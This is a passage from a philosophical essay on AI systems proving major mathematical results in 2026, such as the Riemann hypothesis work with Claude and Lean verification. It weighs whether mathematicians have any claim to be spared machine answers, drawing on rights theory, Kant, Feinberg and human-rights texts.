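Research mathematicians belong to that small group, and in 2026 machines began to solve problems that some of them had hoped to solve themselves. This is the nearest real case to the situation philosophers imagine, although no system came close to knowing everything. Mathematicians said a good deal about what they thought they were losing.

### From unit distances to the Riemann hypothesis

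In May, OpenAI announced that AI had solved the unit-distance problem, which Paul Erdős posed in 1946. The problem is to find how many pairs of points can be exactly one unit apart when a given number of points are placed on a plane. Sloman (2026) reports in *Mathematicians sign declaration to rein in AI use* that the news shocked many mathematicians and excited some.

The next result concerned the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the zeta function, which encodes how the prime numbers are distributed. The function equals zero at the negative even integers and at infinitely many other points. Riemann conjectured that these other zeros all have real part 1/2, so that they lie on one vertical line in the complex plane, called the critical line. Each of them adds a kind of wave to the count of the primes, and the further right a zero lies, the faster its wave grows. The hypothesis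 therefore implies that the primes thin out about as regularly as possible.

In August, the Anthropic mathematicians Levent Alpöge and Ralph Furman used Claude to prove that slightly more than two thirds of the nontrivial zeros of the Riemann zeta function lie on the critical line. The previous record was slightly more than 5/12. Anthropic described the result as an unintended by-product, because Claude was originally asked to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which states that all of these zeros lie on the line, and could not.

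On 8 September, OpenAI announced its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether a smoothly flowing fluid can develop a singularity, a point where the equations break down. OpenAI's answer was yes. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*, OpenAI solved a version in which an outside force acts on the fluid. On the same day, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University posted papers about similar breakdowns in certain fluid equations. In November they announced their own Navier–Stokes solution, which Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* calls stronger than OpenAI's.

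OpenAI released its 722 papers in October. Its preprints that autumn included two on the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, which says that the real parts of the zeros all stay below some fixed number smaller than 1. Before 2026 nobody had shown that such a number exists. One of the preprints, dated 30 September, claimed that 7/8 works. *Proof of the Quasi Riemann Hypothesis using Q[i]* (2026), a November paper that cites both preprints, gives a proof that uses complex numbers whose real and imaginary parts are both fractions. On 20 November, 51 days after the 7/8 preprint, Alpöge released a proof of the full hypothesis, which he had found with Claude. The full hypothesis implies the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, so the earlier results then had little to add as answers.

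Hours after Alpöge's release, the Stanford mathematician Ravi Vakil announced a rival proof by Alessandro Maria Masullo, a 900-page draft written without AI. Mathematicians are still working through it.

### Seventeen million lines

Alpöge published his proof only in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. Lean can confirm that an argument proves the theorem stated in a file, but not that the statement correctly expresses the Riemann hypothesis. Volunteers therefore made a separate file with only the statement of the hypothesis. They took it from Mathlib, a shared library of formal mathematics, where experts had already vetted it. Two independent programs confirmed that Alpöge had proved exactly this statement, and several others checked the proof itself. A day after the release, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), a joint announcement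 by the Lean and Mathlib communities, certified that both the statement and the proof were correct. According to Sutherland's *RH Lean proof* (2026), one of the checking programs needed only three minutes and fifteen seconds.

News reports differ on whether the proof also covers the generalized Riemann hypothesis. The joint certificate mentions only the classical one. Sutherland checked five theorems, including the corresponding statement for all Dirichlet L-functions. These functions are similar to the zeta function and are used to study primes in patterns such as "one more than a multiple of 4". He adds that "generalized" here refers only to these functions. Some mathematicians use the name for statements about a much larger family, and the proof doesn't settle those.

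Alpöge had said that a written version of the proof came to more than 250,000 pages, a figure repeated by Nautilus and many other outlets. On 23 November he admitted that he had deliberately inflated it, partly as a joke. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) gives the real length as 60,000 pages, which would take about three and a half years to read rather than more than fourteen.

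The proof soon shrank further. Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that on 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude's help, published a version of about 300,000 lines, written to be readable, and another of about 76,000. The shorter version is less than a two-hundredth the length of the original. Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, has written a 265-page account of the ideas. Somebody could read it in a week, but it still lacks readable proofs of several intermediate results.

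On 2 December the Berkeley mathematician Olga Holtz published a six-page note for human readers. MeteoWeb's *L'ipotesi di Riemann spiegata agli esseri umani* (2026) explains that she considers a certain weighted sum over primes and samples it only at the fourth powers 1, 16, 81, 256 and so on. She proves that the Riemann hypothesis is true if an average of these samples stays below a certain bound, because a single zero off the critical line would make the sum swing upwards far enough to exceed it. She doesn't prove that the average stays below the bound, which is the hardest part, and relies on the Lean proof for that. Her reader can understand why the inequality would imply the hypothesis but has to take the inequality on trust, like the mathematician who can cite a machine's lemma but can't follow it.

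The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a solution, has not decided whether to pay Alpöge. Its president, Martin Bridson, told the BBC that the rules date from "a pre-AI era" (International Business Times, *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). The rules require publication in a qualifying outlet, general acceptance by mathematicians and a wait of at least two years (International Business Times, *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis*), so a decision before 2028 is unlikely.

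### How far this is from a machine that knows everything

Claude didn't already have the proof, and it had tried and failed to find one in August. Alpöge directed the successful attempt, which ran from early October to mid-November. He started from Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler branch of mathematics. Stepanov had used a technique from calculus that doesn't work for whole numbers. Alpöge says he found a substitute, a long chain of transformations, and that Claude worked out how long the chain had to be. MeteoWeb credits Claude with suggesting the chain itself, which it calls the creative leap. Alpöge took his description of Claude's part from a machine-written summary and warns that it "might make zero sense", so it may be some time before their respective contributions are clear.

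Levent Alpöge is a hard case for theories of achievement. The Lean and Mathlib communities congratulated him on "this achievement". But Bradford requires that a person understand how his actions bring about the result, and Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes him as saying that he published before he had mastered much of the surrounding mathematics. He probably achieved part of the result. Choosing Stepanov's method took expertise that few people have, but near the end he was more like the supervisors Danaher and Nyholm describe.

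Experts could not tell what was coming either. The most frequently quoted is Terence Tao, a Fields medallist at UCLA. According to Zador, in *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, Tao said on a podcast in October, five weeks before the proof, that the Riemann hypothesis was still beyond AI. He guessed that people and machines together might make more progress around 2050.

Silent knowledge, disclosure and displacement therefore don't quite describe the position of most mathematicians in 2026. Their problems were still open, but a machine might solve any of them without warning. If a mathematician needs six years to solve her problem and thinks there is a 20% chance each year that a machine will solve it, the chance that it stays open long enough is only about one in four. She would be better off in this respect with a superintelligence, because she could ask it at the start whether it had the answer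 and plan accordingly.

Companies also withheld some knowledge for commercial reasons. Alpöge found the proof late on 15 November and then, Mint reports, asked Anthropic's chief executive for permission to announce it, because the company was about to go public. For five days, anyone else trying to settle the hypothesis was working on a problem that a company had already solved. Some delays are longer. Google DeepMind announced in 2024 that its program AlphaProof had solved three difficult competition problems, but took more than a year to publish the methods in a peer-reviewed journal.

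Masullo was presumably still writing during those five days. Landymore reports that he had worked on his rival proof for more than a decade and felt forced to release it early. His case looks like Scott's at the South Pole, with two differences. Masullo had shared his work with other mathematicians months before, so if the draft is correct, he may have had a proof before Claude did. The world also learned nothing new from Scott's arrival, whereas a correct 900-page proof written by somebody who understands it would supply much of what Alpöge's release lacks. If the draft is wrong, Masullo has lost only the time he might have spent repairing it before Claude's proof appeared.

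The August result shows that people can still find something worthwhile after a machine has published. *Zeros of the Riemann Zeta Function on the Critical Line* (Ye, 2026) gives a new proof that more than two thirds of the zeros lie on the line, based on older papers by Enrico Bombieri and by Murty and Zaharescu. Ye asks whether somebody could have combined the methods in those papers 26 years before Claude. If so, the machine took away people's chance to make a discovery that had been within their reach since about 2000.

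### Answers, solutions and games

Buckmaster called the Navier–Stokes result "a Deep Blue–Kasparov moment". In *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, Yates (2026) compares the proof to Move 37, the AlphaGo move against Lee Sedol that astonished professional players. De Toffoli and Duede think such comparisons rest on two mistaken beliefs: that AI has really solved a mathematical problem, and that mathematics consists of solving problems.

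De Toffoli and Duede argue against the first by distinguishing two notions of proof. A logical proof is a valid chain of steps that a machine can check without understanding it. An intelligible proof gives mathematicians ideas they can grasp, teach and use elsewhere. Valid proofs used to be intelligible too, since nobody could write an enormous one without first understanding what made the theorem true. AI can produce one kind without the other. De Toffoli and Duede don't oppose formal checking, and they think an inspiring argument with gaps is at least as serious a problem as a valid proof that nobody understands. They think a solution has to be both valid and intelligible.

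They wrote this about Navier–Stokes, for which OpenAI published a manuscript alongside the Lean code. It applies even more to the Riemann proof, because Alpöge published only the code. The Oxford mathematician James Maynard, another Fields medallist, told reporters that he was "super excited" but found it "slightly unsatisfying" that the proof came from AI. Tao had explained in March that people prize the problem because they expected a proof to need a new kind of mathematics, or a new connection between old kinds. Zador, who is not a mathematician, writes that as far as anyone can yet tell, the proof needed no new kind. If he is right, it did not give mathematicians one of the main things they wanted from it.

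Still, an answer without understanding can be very valuable. Number theorists had proved many results that assume the Riemann hypothesis, and these became theorems as soon as the proof passed its checks. De Toffoli and Duede compare such an answer to the number 42 in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*, but no one had a use ready for 42, as number theorists did for the Riemann hypothesis.

They also concede that future systems will probably produce proofs that are both formally certified and fully intelligible. The events of November suggest that this may happen soon. Sernau's group cut the code in five days with Claude's help. Rubinstein wrote his account with Claude, Codex and Gemini, and Holtz had help from ChatGPT. The first people to explain what machines had proved were already sharing that work with machines. Commentators often predict that this work will become a new role for mathematicians,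 as Techno-Science does in another article.

De Toffoli and Duede therefore rely more on their second point, that mathematics is not a game, or not only a game. Nobody can win mathematics the way a player wins chess by checkmate, so a machine can't beat people at it. They quote Jeremy Avigad, who works on formal proof, as saying that we don't compete with a car when we drive it.

This is less reassuring than it sounds. Suits's definition of a game requires unnecessary obstacles, not an opponent, so the lack of a winner doesn't rule out mathematics becoming a game once the answers are available. People can also lose their role without competing for it. The passenger in Avigad's car isn't competing with it, but cars still left coachmen out of work in 1910.

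Tao's list of what mathematics is for besides solving problems, which De Toffoli and Duede summarize, offers a better reason for hope. It includes developing theories and techniques, understanding the world, sustaining a community, training the next generation, adding to cumulative knowledge and making beautiful things. Solving problems used to serve all of these purposes at once, but De Toffoli and Duede argue that AI breaks this connection. A superintelligence could develop the theories, add to the knowledge and perhaps make the beautiful things. It could help people understand, but it couldn't understand for them or replace mathematicians in their own community. So some of these purposes would remain even if a machine could explain everything perfectly. It is less clear whether the community could stay together without open problems to work on.

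### What the complaints were about

Some of the complaints in 2026 were about credit. Language models reproduce people's ideas, often without attribution, and the Clay Institute's trouble with its prize is also a dispute about credit. Someone whose idea appears unattributed in a machine's proof has a legitimate grievance, but a citation would resolve it, and the grievance is no reason to wish the problem had stayed open.

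Other complaints were about conduct. Buckmaster alleged that the OpenAI researcher Sébastien Bubeck had pressed him to drop Alpöge as a co-author because Alpöge worked for Anthropic. Bubeck called the allegations "false and inflammatory". Journal editors receive more AI proofs than they can vet. Tao, who had appeared in a promotional video for OpenAI a few months earlier, wrote in September that companies were racing to build powerful autonomous systems "regardless of their actual value to society". People could make the same complaints about a human institute that behaved badly, and better behaviour would resolve them.

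The loss of understanding bears more directly on protected inquiry, but it is mostly a reason against protection, as it was for the pupil learning Euclid's proof. Hector Pasten, of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile, said that a proof that was both correct and understood would be "something like a Rosetta Stone" between branches of mathematics. People who want that understanding would want the machine to keep helping them reach it.

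The Week's *What does AI's proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?* collects several opinions on the loss of meaning. The mathematician Eugenia Cheng says the AI proof isn't mathematics at all. She compares it to flying a helicopter to the top of Everest and calling it mountaineering, when it would be a triumph only of helicopter technology. Bradford makes the same comparison, and it works well against the idea that only the summit matters. But no other climb depends on somebody having reached the top of Everest, while a great many theorems depended on the Riemann hypothesis. Mathematics is done partly for its own sake and partly to make further work possible, and people who need a result for further work don't mind who proved it.

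Hannah Fry, another mathematician, worries that pure mathematics could become something people do for "recreational joy", and asks how anyone would then justify paying for a university department. Nestor Guillen, a professor at New York University, is more cheerful, and says people will keep solving problems just as they will keep dancing and writing poetry. But most people who dance do it unpaid, in their spare time, so he and Fry are predicting much the same thing. His comparison is comforting only to those who would be content to do mathematics that way.

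Fry's question about departments leads to the complaint about harm to training, which seems to bear more directly on an entitlement than the other complaints do. A doctoral student needs an open problem that she can expect to solve in three or four years. If machines solve the problems at that level, her supervisor can offer her only solved problems or ones too hard for the machines, which will usually be too hard for her too. Neither more openness from the companies nor clearer proofs would help. So far this harm is feared rather than established, because the whole episode has lasted less time than one doctorate. It gives a reason to protect a supply of suitable problems for students, but hardly any reason to have kept the Riemann hypothesis for professors.

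### What mathematicians asked for

About sixty researchers and policymakers met at Leiden University in the autumn of 2025 to discuss what machines would do to mathematics. The meeting led to the Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics, published around the beginning of June 2026. According to Sloman, its most important demands are that authors disclose their use of AI, that every paper go through peer review, and that governments help academics keep up with companies, for example with public funding and legal resources. Part of the reasoning is that anyone with the right expertise can verify a human proof, whereas AI makes subtle errors that are hard to spot. Formal checking has since weakened that argument, at least for results that somebody has formalized in Lean.

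Twenty-five Fields medallists, including Tao, released a statement on 11 September, three days after the Navier–Stokes announcement. *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion* (Howlett, 2026) reports that the medallists described a "severe misalignment" between the goals of AI companies, which want to solve famous problems to demonstrate their models, and the goal of mathematics, which is "conceptual understanding and insight". They fear that the "mass production" of proofs endangers the human culture of mathematics, and they regard the field as a test case for other sciences and creative professions.

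In the same week, a group of mathematicians launched the Association for Human Mathematics, which they had begun planning before the Navier–Stokes news. The association shares the view that mathematics is a test case. Naomi Sweeting of MIT, an early signatory of the medallists' declaration, told Howlett that they were trying to build a future "that's good for humans and good for mathematics".

The Leiden demands listed by Sloman would change how people and companies use machines, but none would reserve a problem for people. The medallists' objection to mass production comes closer to that, because a slower pace would leave more problems open for longer. Still, someone can object to the pace without believing that people have a right to any particular problem.

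The nearest precedent for holding results back comes from a human mathematician. In *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994), William Thurston describes how other mathematicians left the study of foliations, which are ways of dividing a space into layers, as he proved one theorem after another as a young man. Within a few years they were advising one another to stay out because Thurston was cleaning it out, though he didn't think the field had run out of good questions. He had assumed that his colleagues wanted powerful theorems, but he came to believe that they wanted to understand the subject for themselves and also needed some of the credit.

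Thurston took a different approach when he later made a great discovery about three-dimensional spaces. He spent his time explaining his way of thinking and was slow to publish proofs he knew how to give, which left other people room to find their own. He thought the field did much better as a result. De Toffoli and Duede recall that Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn disagreed, complaining in 1993 that a major insight with incomplete proofs could become a "roadblock rather than an inspiration", because building on a result that nobody has fully written down is risky and finishing someone else's theorem brings little glory.

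## Whether anyone is wronged

The mathematicians who left the study of foliations because William Thurston was proving everything lost something, but few of them would have said he had wronged them. When he later held back proofs so that others could find their own, he was being generous. Generosity is not enough to support step 3 of the argument for an entitlement, which is that others owe people inquiry.

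### Duties owed to a particular person

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rights* says that one person has a claim that another do something if and only if the other has a duty to her to do it. An employer owes his cook her wages, so if he doesn't pay, he wrongs her, and she can expect the money and an apology. If he is rich and gives nothing to charity, he may also be acting wrongly, but he doesn't owe the money to any particular poor person, so none of them can demand it. Letting human mathematics die out could likewise be wrong without wronging anyone.

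Some rights, which philosophers call privileges, involve no claim on others. Someone who finds a shell on a beach may pick it up because she has no duty to leave it there. But nobody has a duty to leave it for her, so she has no complaint if another walker gets to it first. An unsolved problem seems similar to the shell, and a mathematician would need some basis for a claim to it that the walker lacks.

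People who say that humans are entitled to inquiry could mean any of three things. A claim not to be obstructed would forbid others from stopping the mathematician's work, for instance by banning her research or shutting her out of libraries. A claim to the means of inquiry would require somebody to provide teachers, time and money. A claim to silence would require everyone who has a machine's answers to keep them from her, or from the public. The claim to silence is by far the most demanding, and protected inquiry usually requires it.

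Interest theorists hold that rights exist to protect their holders' interests. On the legal philosopher Joseph Raz's version, a person has a right if some aspect of her well-being is a sufficient reason to hold others to a duty. So we have to ask how much each duty would burden others. An interest in inquiry could easily justify a duty not to obstruct it, which burdens other people very little. The same interest may not justify a duty to keep silent about the answer, because everyone who wanted the answer would have to go without it. Even a strong interest sometimes justifies no duty. If a man's wife has a winning lottery ticket, he has a strong interest in the lottery paying her, but it owes the money to her, not to him.

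According to the will theory of rights, a right gives its holder control over somebody else's duty. She can insist on the duty or waive it, as a friend can let you off a promise to drive her home. This suits a request that a machine not tell her the answer, since she can change her mind whenever she likes, but it suits public silence badly. If a thousand number theorists each had a claim that nobody publish a certain proof, each could veto what everybody else could read. Even if each were 99.5% likely to agree to publication, independently of the others, the chance that all of them would agree is less than 1%.

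### Whether humanity could hold the claim

Giving the claim to a group, rather than to each member, would avoid the thousand vetoes. Raz allows that a group can have a right to a public good when its members' interests together justify a duty, even if no single member's interest would. A living mathematical tradition may be a good of this kind. Lederman values belonging to one without being among its leading figures, but nobody could be expected to maintain a whole tradition for him alone.

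Other people's interests can also help to justify an individual's right. Raz thinks a journalist's right to protect his sources rests mainly on the public's interest in an independent press. A society might similarly protect mathematicians so that somebody could still tell if a machine's proofs were wrong. The philosopher Frances Kamm objects that the journalist's own interest is then not enough to justify the duty to respect his right. Her objection applies to mathematicians too, and they might also lose their protection once machines became reliable.

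If the claim belongs to humanity, humanity can also waive it. Some people want to prove theorems and some want to read the proofs, but many more don't care about either. A majority might well waive the claim in return for cheaper medicine, which would leave the mathematicians without one. They would be less likely to waive a claim that belonged only to their own community, but it is harder to see why everyone else would owe that community silence.

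The group version works better as a claim to take part in the decision. Someone who learned that a company had settled every open question in number theory over a weekend could reasonably complain that nobody had asked her, even if she would have voted in favour. Her complaint would be against the company, or a government that should have consulted people, since a machine may not be capable of having obligations.

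### Doing things for people who can do them

In *The Metaphysics of Morals* (1797), Immanuel Kant says that people have a duty to promote their own perfection and other people's happiness. They don't need a duty to pursue their own happiness, he says, because they already want it, and they can have no duty to perfect another person. A person's perfection lies in being able to set his own ends by his own idea of duty, which, in the translation that *Beneficence and Other Duties of Love* quotes, is "something that only the other himself can do".

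If Kant is right, a superintelligence could make people happy but could not perfect them, however much it knew. But he is denying that anyone has a duty to perfect anyone else, so a perfectionist who values inquiry because it develops her reason and will can't use his argument to show that others owe her that development. On Kant's view, she owes it to herself. He also seems to overstate his point, since teachers help to perfect their pupils. They can't set a pupil's ends for her, but they can give her the means to pursue them. Kant's argument is therefore compatible with a claim to the means of inquiry, but does little to establish one.

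Kant is more useful on how to help people. In *The Metaphysics of Morals*, he says that we can't benefit another adult by forcing on him a gift that suits our own idea of happiness. *Beneficence and Other Duties of Love* connects this passage with his opposition to paternalism.

Suppose a man with a stammer is halfway through a sentence when a friend finishes it for him. The friend gets every word right and saves him half a minute. The man may still feel insulted, because the friend has treated him as someone who can't speak for himself. Seana Shiffrin, a philosopher at UCLA, argued in 2000 that paternalism is disrespectful for this kind of reason. The paternalist takes over a decision or task that properly belongs to someone else, because he thinks his own judgement or ability is better. This can be disrespectful even when the other person benefits.

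If a mathematician asked a machine to let her work and it gave her a proof anyway, it would be behaving like the friend. She could complain to the company that made the machine, even if the proof was a great help. But the Riemann hypothesis, unlike the man's sentence, never belonged to anyone. A company that publishes a proof is not taking over her affairs and may not know that she exists. So she may have a claim against unwanted help, a private version of the claim to silence, but this argument gives her no claim to have the company keep its results from the public.

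The argument also counts against some forms of protection. If a superintelligence hid answers because it decided they were bad for people's characters, it would be treating capable adults as children, and they would have at least as good a complaint as the man with the stammer. They would not have this complaint if they had chosen the protection themselves and were free to change their minds.

### A child's open future

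In "The Child's Right to an Open Future" (1980), the American philosopher Joel Feinberg describes rights that adults must hold in trust for a child until she is old enough to use them. A six-year-old can't choose a career, but her parents can violate her right to choose one by bringing her up in a way that leaves her with only one option at twenty. Feinberg discusses *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972), the US Supreme Court case in which Amish families won the right to take their children out of school after the eighth grade. A child whose education fits her only for life on an Amish farm will find it very hard to become an engineer.

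This is a good argument for a claim to the means of inquiry. Suppose a girl has a gift for mathematics, but nobody teaches it any more because machines do it all. She will grow up unable to do something she might have loved. Like Judith in Hirji's story, she will never find out what she could have done. Unlike a professor whose department closes, she will never have had the chance to learn the subject. If her school drops mathematics because machines can do it, the school fails her in particular.

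Feinberg's right to an open future gives a much weaker reason to leave problems unsolved. He was concerned with adults who prevent a child from taking up opportunities that the world still offers. Parents don't wrong a child by having her in a century with no undiscovered continents. Nor can any child keep every option open, since time spent at the piano can't be spent on gymnastics. A girl who learns mathematics and then finds that machines have solved every problem has lost an opportunity, but she keeps her ability and can use it to understand what the machines found.

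Perhaps part of the ability to do research develops only through work on unsolved problems. The right would then extend to a supply of such problems for students. But a student can practise choosing methods and recovering from mistakes on a solved problem if she hasn't seen the solution. Showing that such practice isn't enough would require evidence about how researchers learn.

### What the human rights texts provide

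Human rights law comes closer than most philosophy to recognizing a claim to inquiry. Porsdam and Porsdam Mann's introduction to *The Right to Science* opens with Article 27 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights (1948), under which everyone has the right "freely to participate in the cultural life of the community" and "to share in scientific advancement and its benefits". Article 15 of the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, a 1966 treaty, is narrower. It includes the right to take part in cultural life, but its clause on science mentions only enjoying "the benefits of scientific progress and its applications".

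A draft article dated 31 December 1945, which Schabas (2023) reproduces in *Codifying the human right to science*, also dealt mainly with benefits. Its drafters wanted everyone to share in what science produced, and they wanted to stop companies from using patents to create monopolies.

The best case for a right to do science comes from the UN Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, the expert committee that monitors the covenant. Its *General comment No. 25* (2020) rejects any rigid division between scientists who produce knowledge and a public that only receives the benefits. It notes that the French, Spanish and Russian versions of Article 27 use words for participating where the English has "share". It counts "the development of the critical mind and faculties associated with doing science" among the benefits of science, which is close to perfectionism. It also says states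 should help ordinary people take part, not just refrain from stopping them.

The Committee also borrows UNESCO's idea of science as an enterprise in which "humankind" makes an organized attempt to discover how things are connected, and adds that knowledge based solely on authority is not science. If people only accepted a machine's answers and had no way to check them, they would have no science in this sense to take part in. A person could therefore argue that her right to participate requires some human science to continue. But this would not require any particular problem to stay open, and people could satisfy the definition by testing the machine's answers.

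On the whole, the Committee gives good support to the first two claims and very little to the third. Its members want everyone to have an "open opportunity to participate in scientific progress, without discrimination", but they are thinking of barriers such as poor schooling and prejudice against women. They ask states to pay for education and research, and they presume strongly against removing programmes that science needs. A government that closed its mathematics departments because machines were cheaper would therefore have to justify the decision. For people who lose their jobs to new technology, however, they recommend vocational training and help finding other work, but don't ask states to preserve the old jobs.

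Much of the same document counts against keeping machine results secret. The UN Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights wants states to spread scientific knowledge widely and holds that scientists have, in principle, a right to publish. It also holds that states must give everyone access to the best available applications of science necessary for their health. A secrecy law would limit these rights, so to be acceptable it would have to promote the general welfare, restrict people no more than necessary, and do at least as much good as harm. A mathematician who doesn't want to see a proof can often avoid reading it, so banning its publication would probably restrict everyone else more than necessary.

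The members are more sympathetic to the claim that people should have a say. They read the covenant as giving everyone a right to take part in decisions about the direction of science, and they want citizens involved in some decisions about adopting new technology. Such involvement would at least have given people a chance to object before the weekend when number theory ended.

No government has to accept the Committee's interpretation, because general comments are not binding, as Mazibrada, Plozza and Porsdam Mann note in *Innovating in uncharted terrain*. A treaty also can't settle by itself what people morally owe one another, though it is some evidence that many governments thought participation in culture and access to science were important.

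### Losing to someone else

Scientists already beat one another to discoveries. In 1953 James Watson and Francis Crick worked out the structure of DNA before Linus Pauling, and they did not wrong him by doing so. Rosalind Franklin had a stronger complaint because they had used her data without asking her, but it would be about the use of her data and who got the credit, not about the discovery itself. In *On Liberty*, Mill says that whoever succeeds in a crowded profession or a competitive examination gains from other people's disappointment. He argues that society gives the losers no right to be spared this disappointment unless the winner used force, fraud or treachery.

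Polar explorers had similar ideas. Amundsen had let people think he was going to the North Pole, and Scott learned otherwise from a telegram that reached him in Melbourne in October 1910. Many of Scott's supporters thought the secrecy was underhand. They were objecting to the lack of fair warning, and Amundsen could have announced his plans earlier and still won.

Scott had a stronger complaint against Ernest Shackleton. In 1907 he persuaded Shackleton to promise not to use McMurdo Sound, where Scott had based his first expedition. Shackleton couldn't find a safe place to land elsewhere and broke the promise. Scott didn't own McMurdo Sound, and without the promise he would have had little to complain about. Similarly, if an AI company promised mathematicians that it would leave certain problems alone, they would have a claim to silence from that company, though not from its competitors.

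Mill was writing about competition among people, where someone who fails one examination can usually take another, but a machine might win every time. John Locke, in his *Second Treatise of Government* (1689), held that people could make unowned things their own by working on them if they left "enough, and as good" for others. A man who takes a long drink from a river harms nobody, because plenty of water is left. But if the number of worthwhile discoveries within human reach is limited, a company that makes them all has not left enough for anyone else. Similarly, the woman on the beach can't complain if another walker takes one shell, but she might have a complaint if he clears the beach with a mechanical digger.

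Appealing to Locke's condition is the most promising way to turn the scarcity argument into a complaint. Its weakness is that a company that publishes a theorem does not keep other people from using it. Nozick, who adapts the condition in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, asks whether taking something leaves others worse off than if it had stayed available to everyone. Most people would be better off with the published results of machine science, though a few mathematicians might be worse off overall and might be due some compensation. The public would have a better complaint under Locke's condition against a company that makes discoveries and hoards them.

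### Urgency and expensive tastes

Mathematicians might suffer a great deal from the loss of their problems without having a strong claim on anybody to prevent it. Scanlon (1975) argues in *Preference and urgency* that we ordinarily judge the urgency of a person's claim by an objective standard, not by that person's own preferences. His example, which Matt Bruenig quotes in a blog post, is a man who would give up a decent diet to build a monument to his god. The man's claim on strangers for help with the monument is weaker than his claim for help in getting enough to eat, even if both required the same sacrifice from them.

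A mathematician may give up money, sleep and holidays to work on a theorem for six years. This shows how much she cares about it, but it doesn't show that strangers should go without the answer for her sake. A patient has a stronger claim to treatment, even if he wants it less than she wants to prove her theorem.

Scanlon concedes that the man may have some claim to help with a project that matters so much to him, and he finds the reasons for using an objective standard inconclusive and possibly circular. An objective standard could also rank mathematics well above the monument, because mathematics is a greater good. But something can be among the best things in life without being urgent, since nearly everyone lives without proving a new theorem and many of them live well.

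Bruenig objects to using Scanlon's argument to oppose cash payments from the state, because he regards them as the recipients' own income, not as aid. If building monuments is a bad use of income, he says, the state should forbid it to rich and poor alike. This is a good reason not to make a mathematician justify how she spends a basic income. If it covered her living costs, she could work on whatever she liked without proving that the work was urgent. But it would not be enough to pay everyone who wanted the answer to her problem to do without it.

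The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin raised a related difficulty in 1981. He imagines Louis, who sets out to acquire expensive tastes and ends up wanting plovers' eggs and old claret. If justice required everyone to be equally satisfied, Louis would have to get more money than other people, and it seems unfair that they should pay for tastes he chose to acquire. Suppose one mathematician is happy to prove known theorems again, while another is happy only with problems that no person or machine has solved. To satisfy the second, everyone else would have to go without the solutions to those problems.

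G. A. Cohen, a political philosopher at Oxford, replied in 1989 that many people can't help having expensive tastes. In his example, Fred loves fishing, which he can afford, and Paul loves photography, which he can't. Paul didn't choose to love photography and he hates fishing, so Cohen thinks Paul has a claim to help. Many mathematicians are more like Paul than Louis. When they came to love unsolved problems, the problems were plentiful and cost nobody anything. Universities also encouraged the taste, as Lederman's did when it trained him to produce knowledge rather than just acquire it.

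But someone can help Paul by buying him film, which takes a little money from other people but doesn't deprive them of any photographs. The equivalent for a mathematician would be a pension, or time and money to study something else. The case for helping her also depends partly on when she was born. She made her plans before the machines arrived, and had good reason to expect that the problems would still be unsolved. A child born afterwards can grow up knowing that they won't be, and may never acquire a taste for working on them.

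### Secrets, publication and closed departments

A company doesn't wrong a mathematician merely by having an undisclosed proof of the result she is working on. She can do the same work and achieve the same thing, and nobody has obstructed her. She would have a complaint if the company lied when she asked whether its machine had a proof. It is less clear whether the company may say nothing while she spends six years on a problem its machine has already solved. Six years is a large part of a career, and if the company knew what she was working on, warning her would take almost no effort. On Raz's theory, her interest could be enough to justify a duty to warn her.

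Other people may have a more serious complaint about silence. If a company has a cure and withholds it so that researchers can look for it themselves, a patient who dies in the meantime has lost far more than the researchers would have lost by reading the answer.

Disclosure doesn't ordinarily wrong anyone either, for the same reasons that Watson and Crick didn't wrong Pauling. The exceptions involve a further wrong, such as a broken promise or the misuse of somebody's unpublished work. A mathematician who doesn't want to know an answer can still expect her own AI not to tell her, and she can ask her friends not to, but newspapers have no duty to leave out the news for her sake.

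People displaced by machines have better grounds for complaint, though often no one is obviously to blame. A government that forbade people to do mathematics without a machine would plainly wrong them, but it is much more likely that universities would gradually stop hiring. A professor who lost her job this way would have the same claims as any other worker replaced by a machine, including reasonable notice and help finding other work. She may want the machines gone altogether, but a coachman who lost his job in 1910 had just as much reason to want the same of cars.

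A doctoral student has a further claim against her university, which accepted her on the understanding that she could earn a degree with an original result. If machines make original results impossible at her level, the university owes her either a suitable problem or another way to earn the degree. It could ask her to find a proof that is easier for people to understand than the machine's, or to explain a machine proof that nobody has yet explained.

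Children have the strongest claim to the means of inquiry, because they can't decide whether they want a life of mathematics until somebody has taught them some. Most of the mathematics they need to make that decision has been in textbooks for centuries.

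## What protecting human inquiry would require

A school can teach a child known mathematics without withholding anything from anyone. Leaving unanswered questions for her to work on is harder, because someone has to limit what the superintelligence works on or what it tells people. There are several ways to do this, and very different people would have to give something up under each.

### Five arrangements

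The mildest restriction would let the machine and the company that runs it give answers only to people who ask. This requires no deception, and everyone can decide whether to ask. Outsiders lose little, though the restriction could matter to people who would benefit from an answer they don't know to ask for. However, the mathematician is left with the worse kind of silent knowledge, since anyone could get her theorem by asking. Employers who want results can ask too, so the machine would still displace researchers.

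The silence is also unlikely to last. Suppose 1,000 people work in her field, and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance every year of asking for the proof and sharing it. If they act independently, the chance that nobody does so during the six years she needs is about 0.2%. When a superintelligence gives answers on request, its answers to problems that many people care about soon become public.

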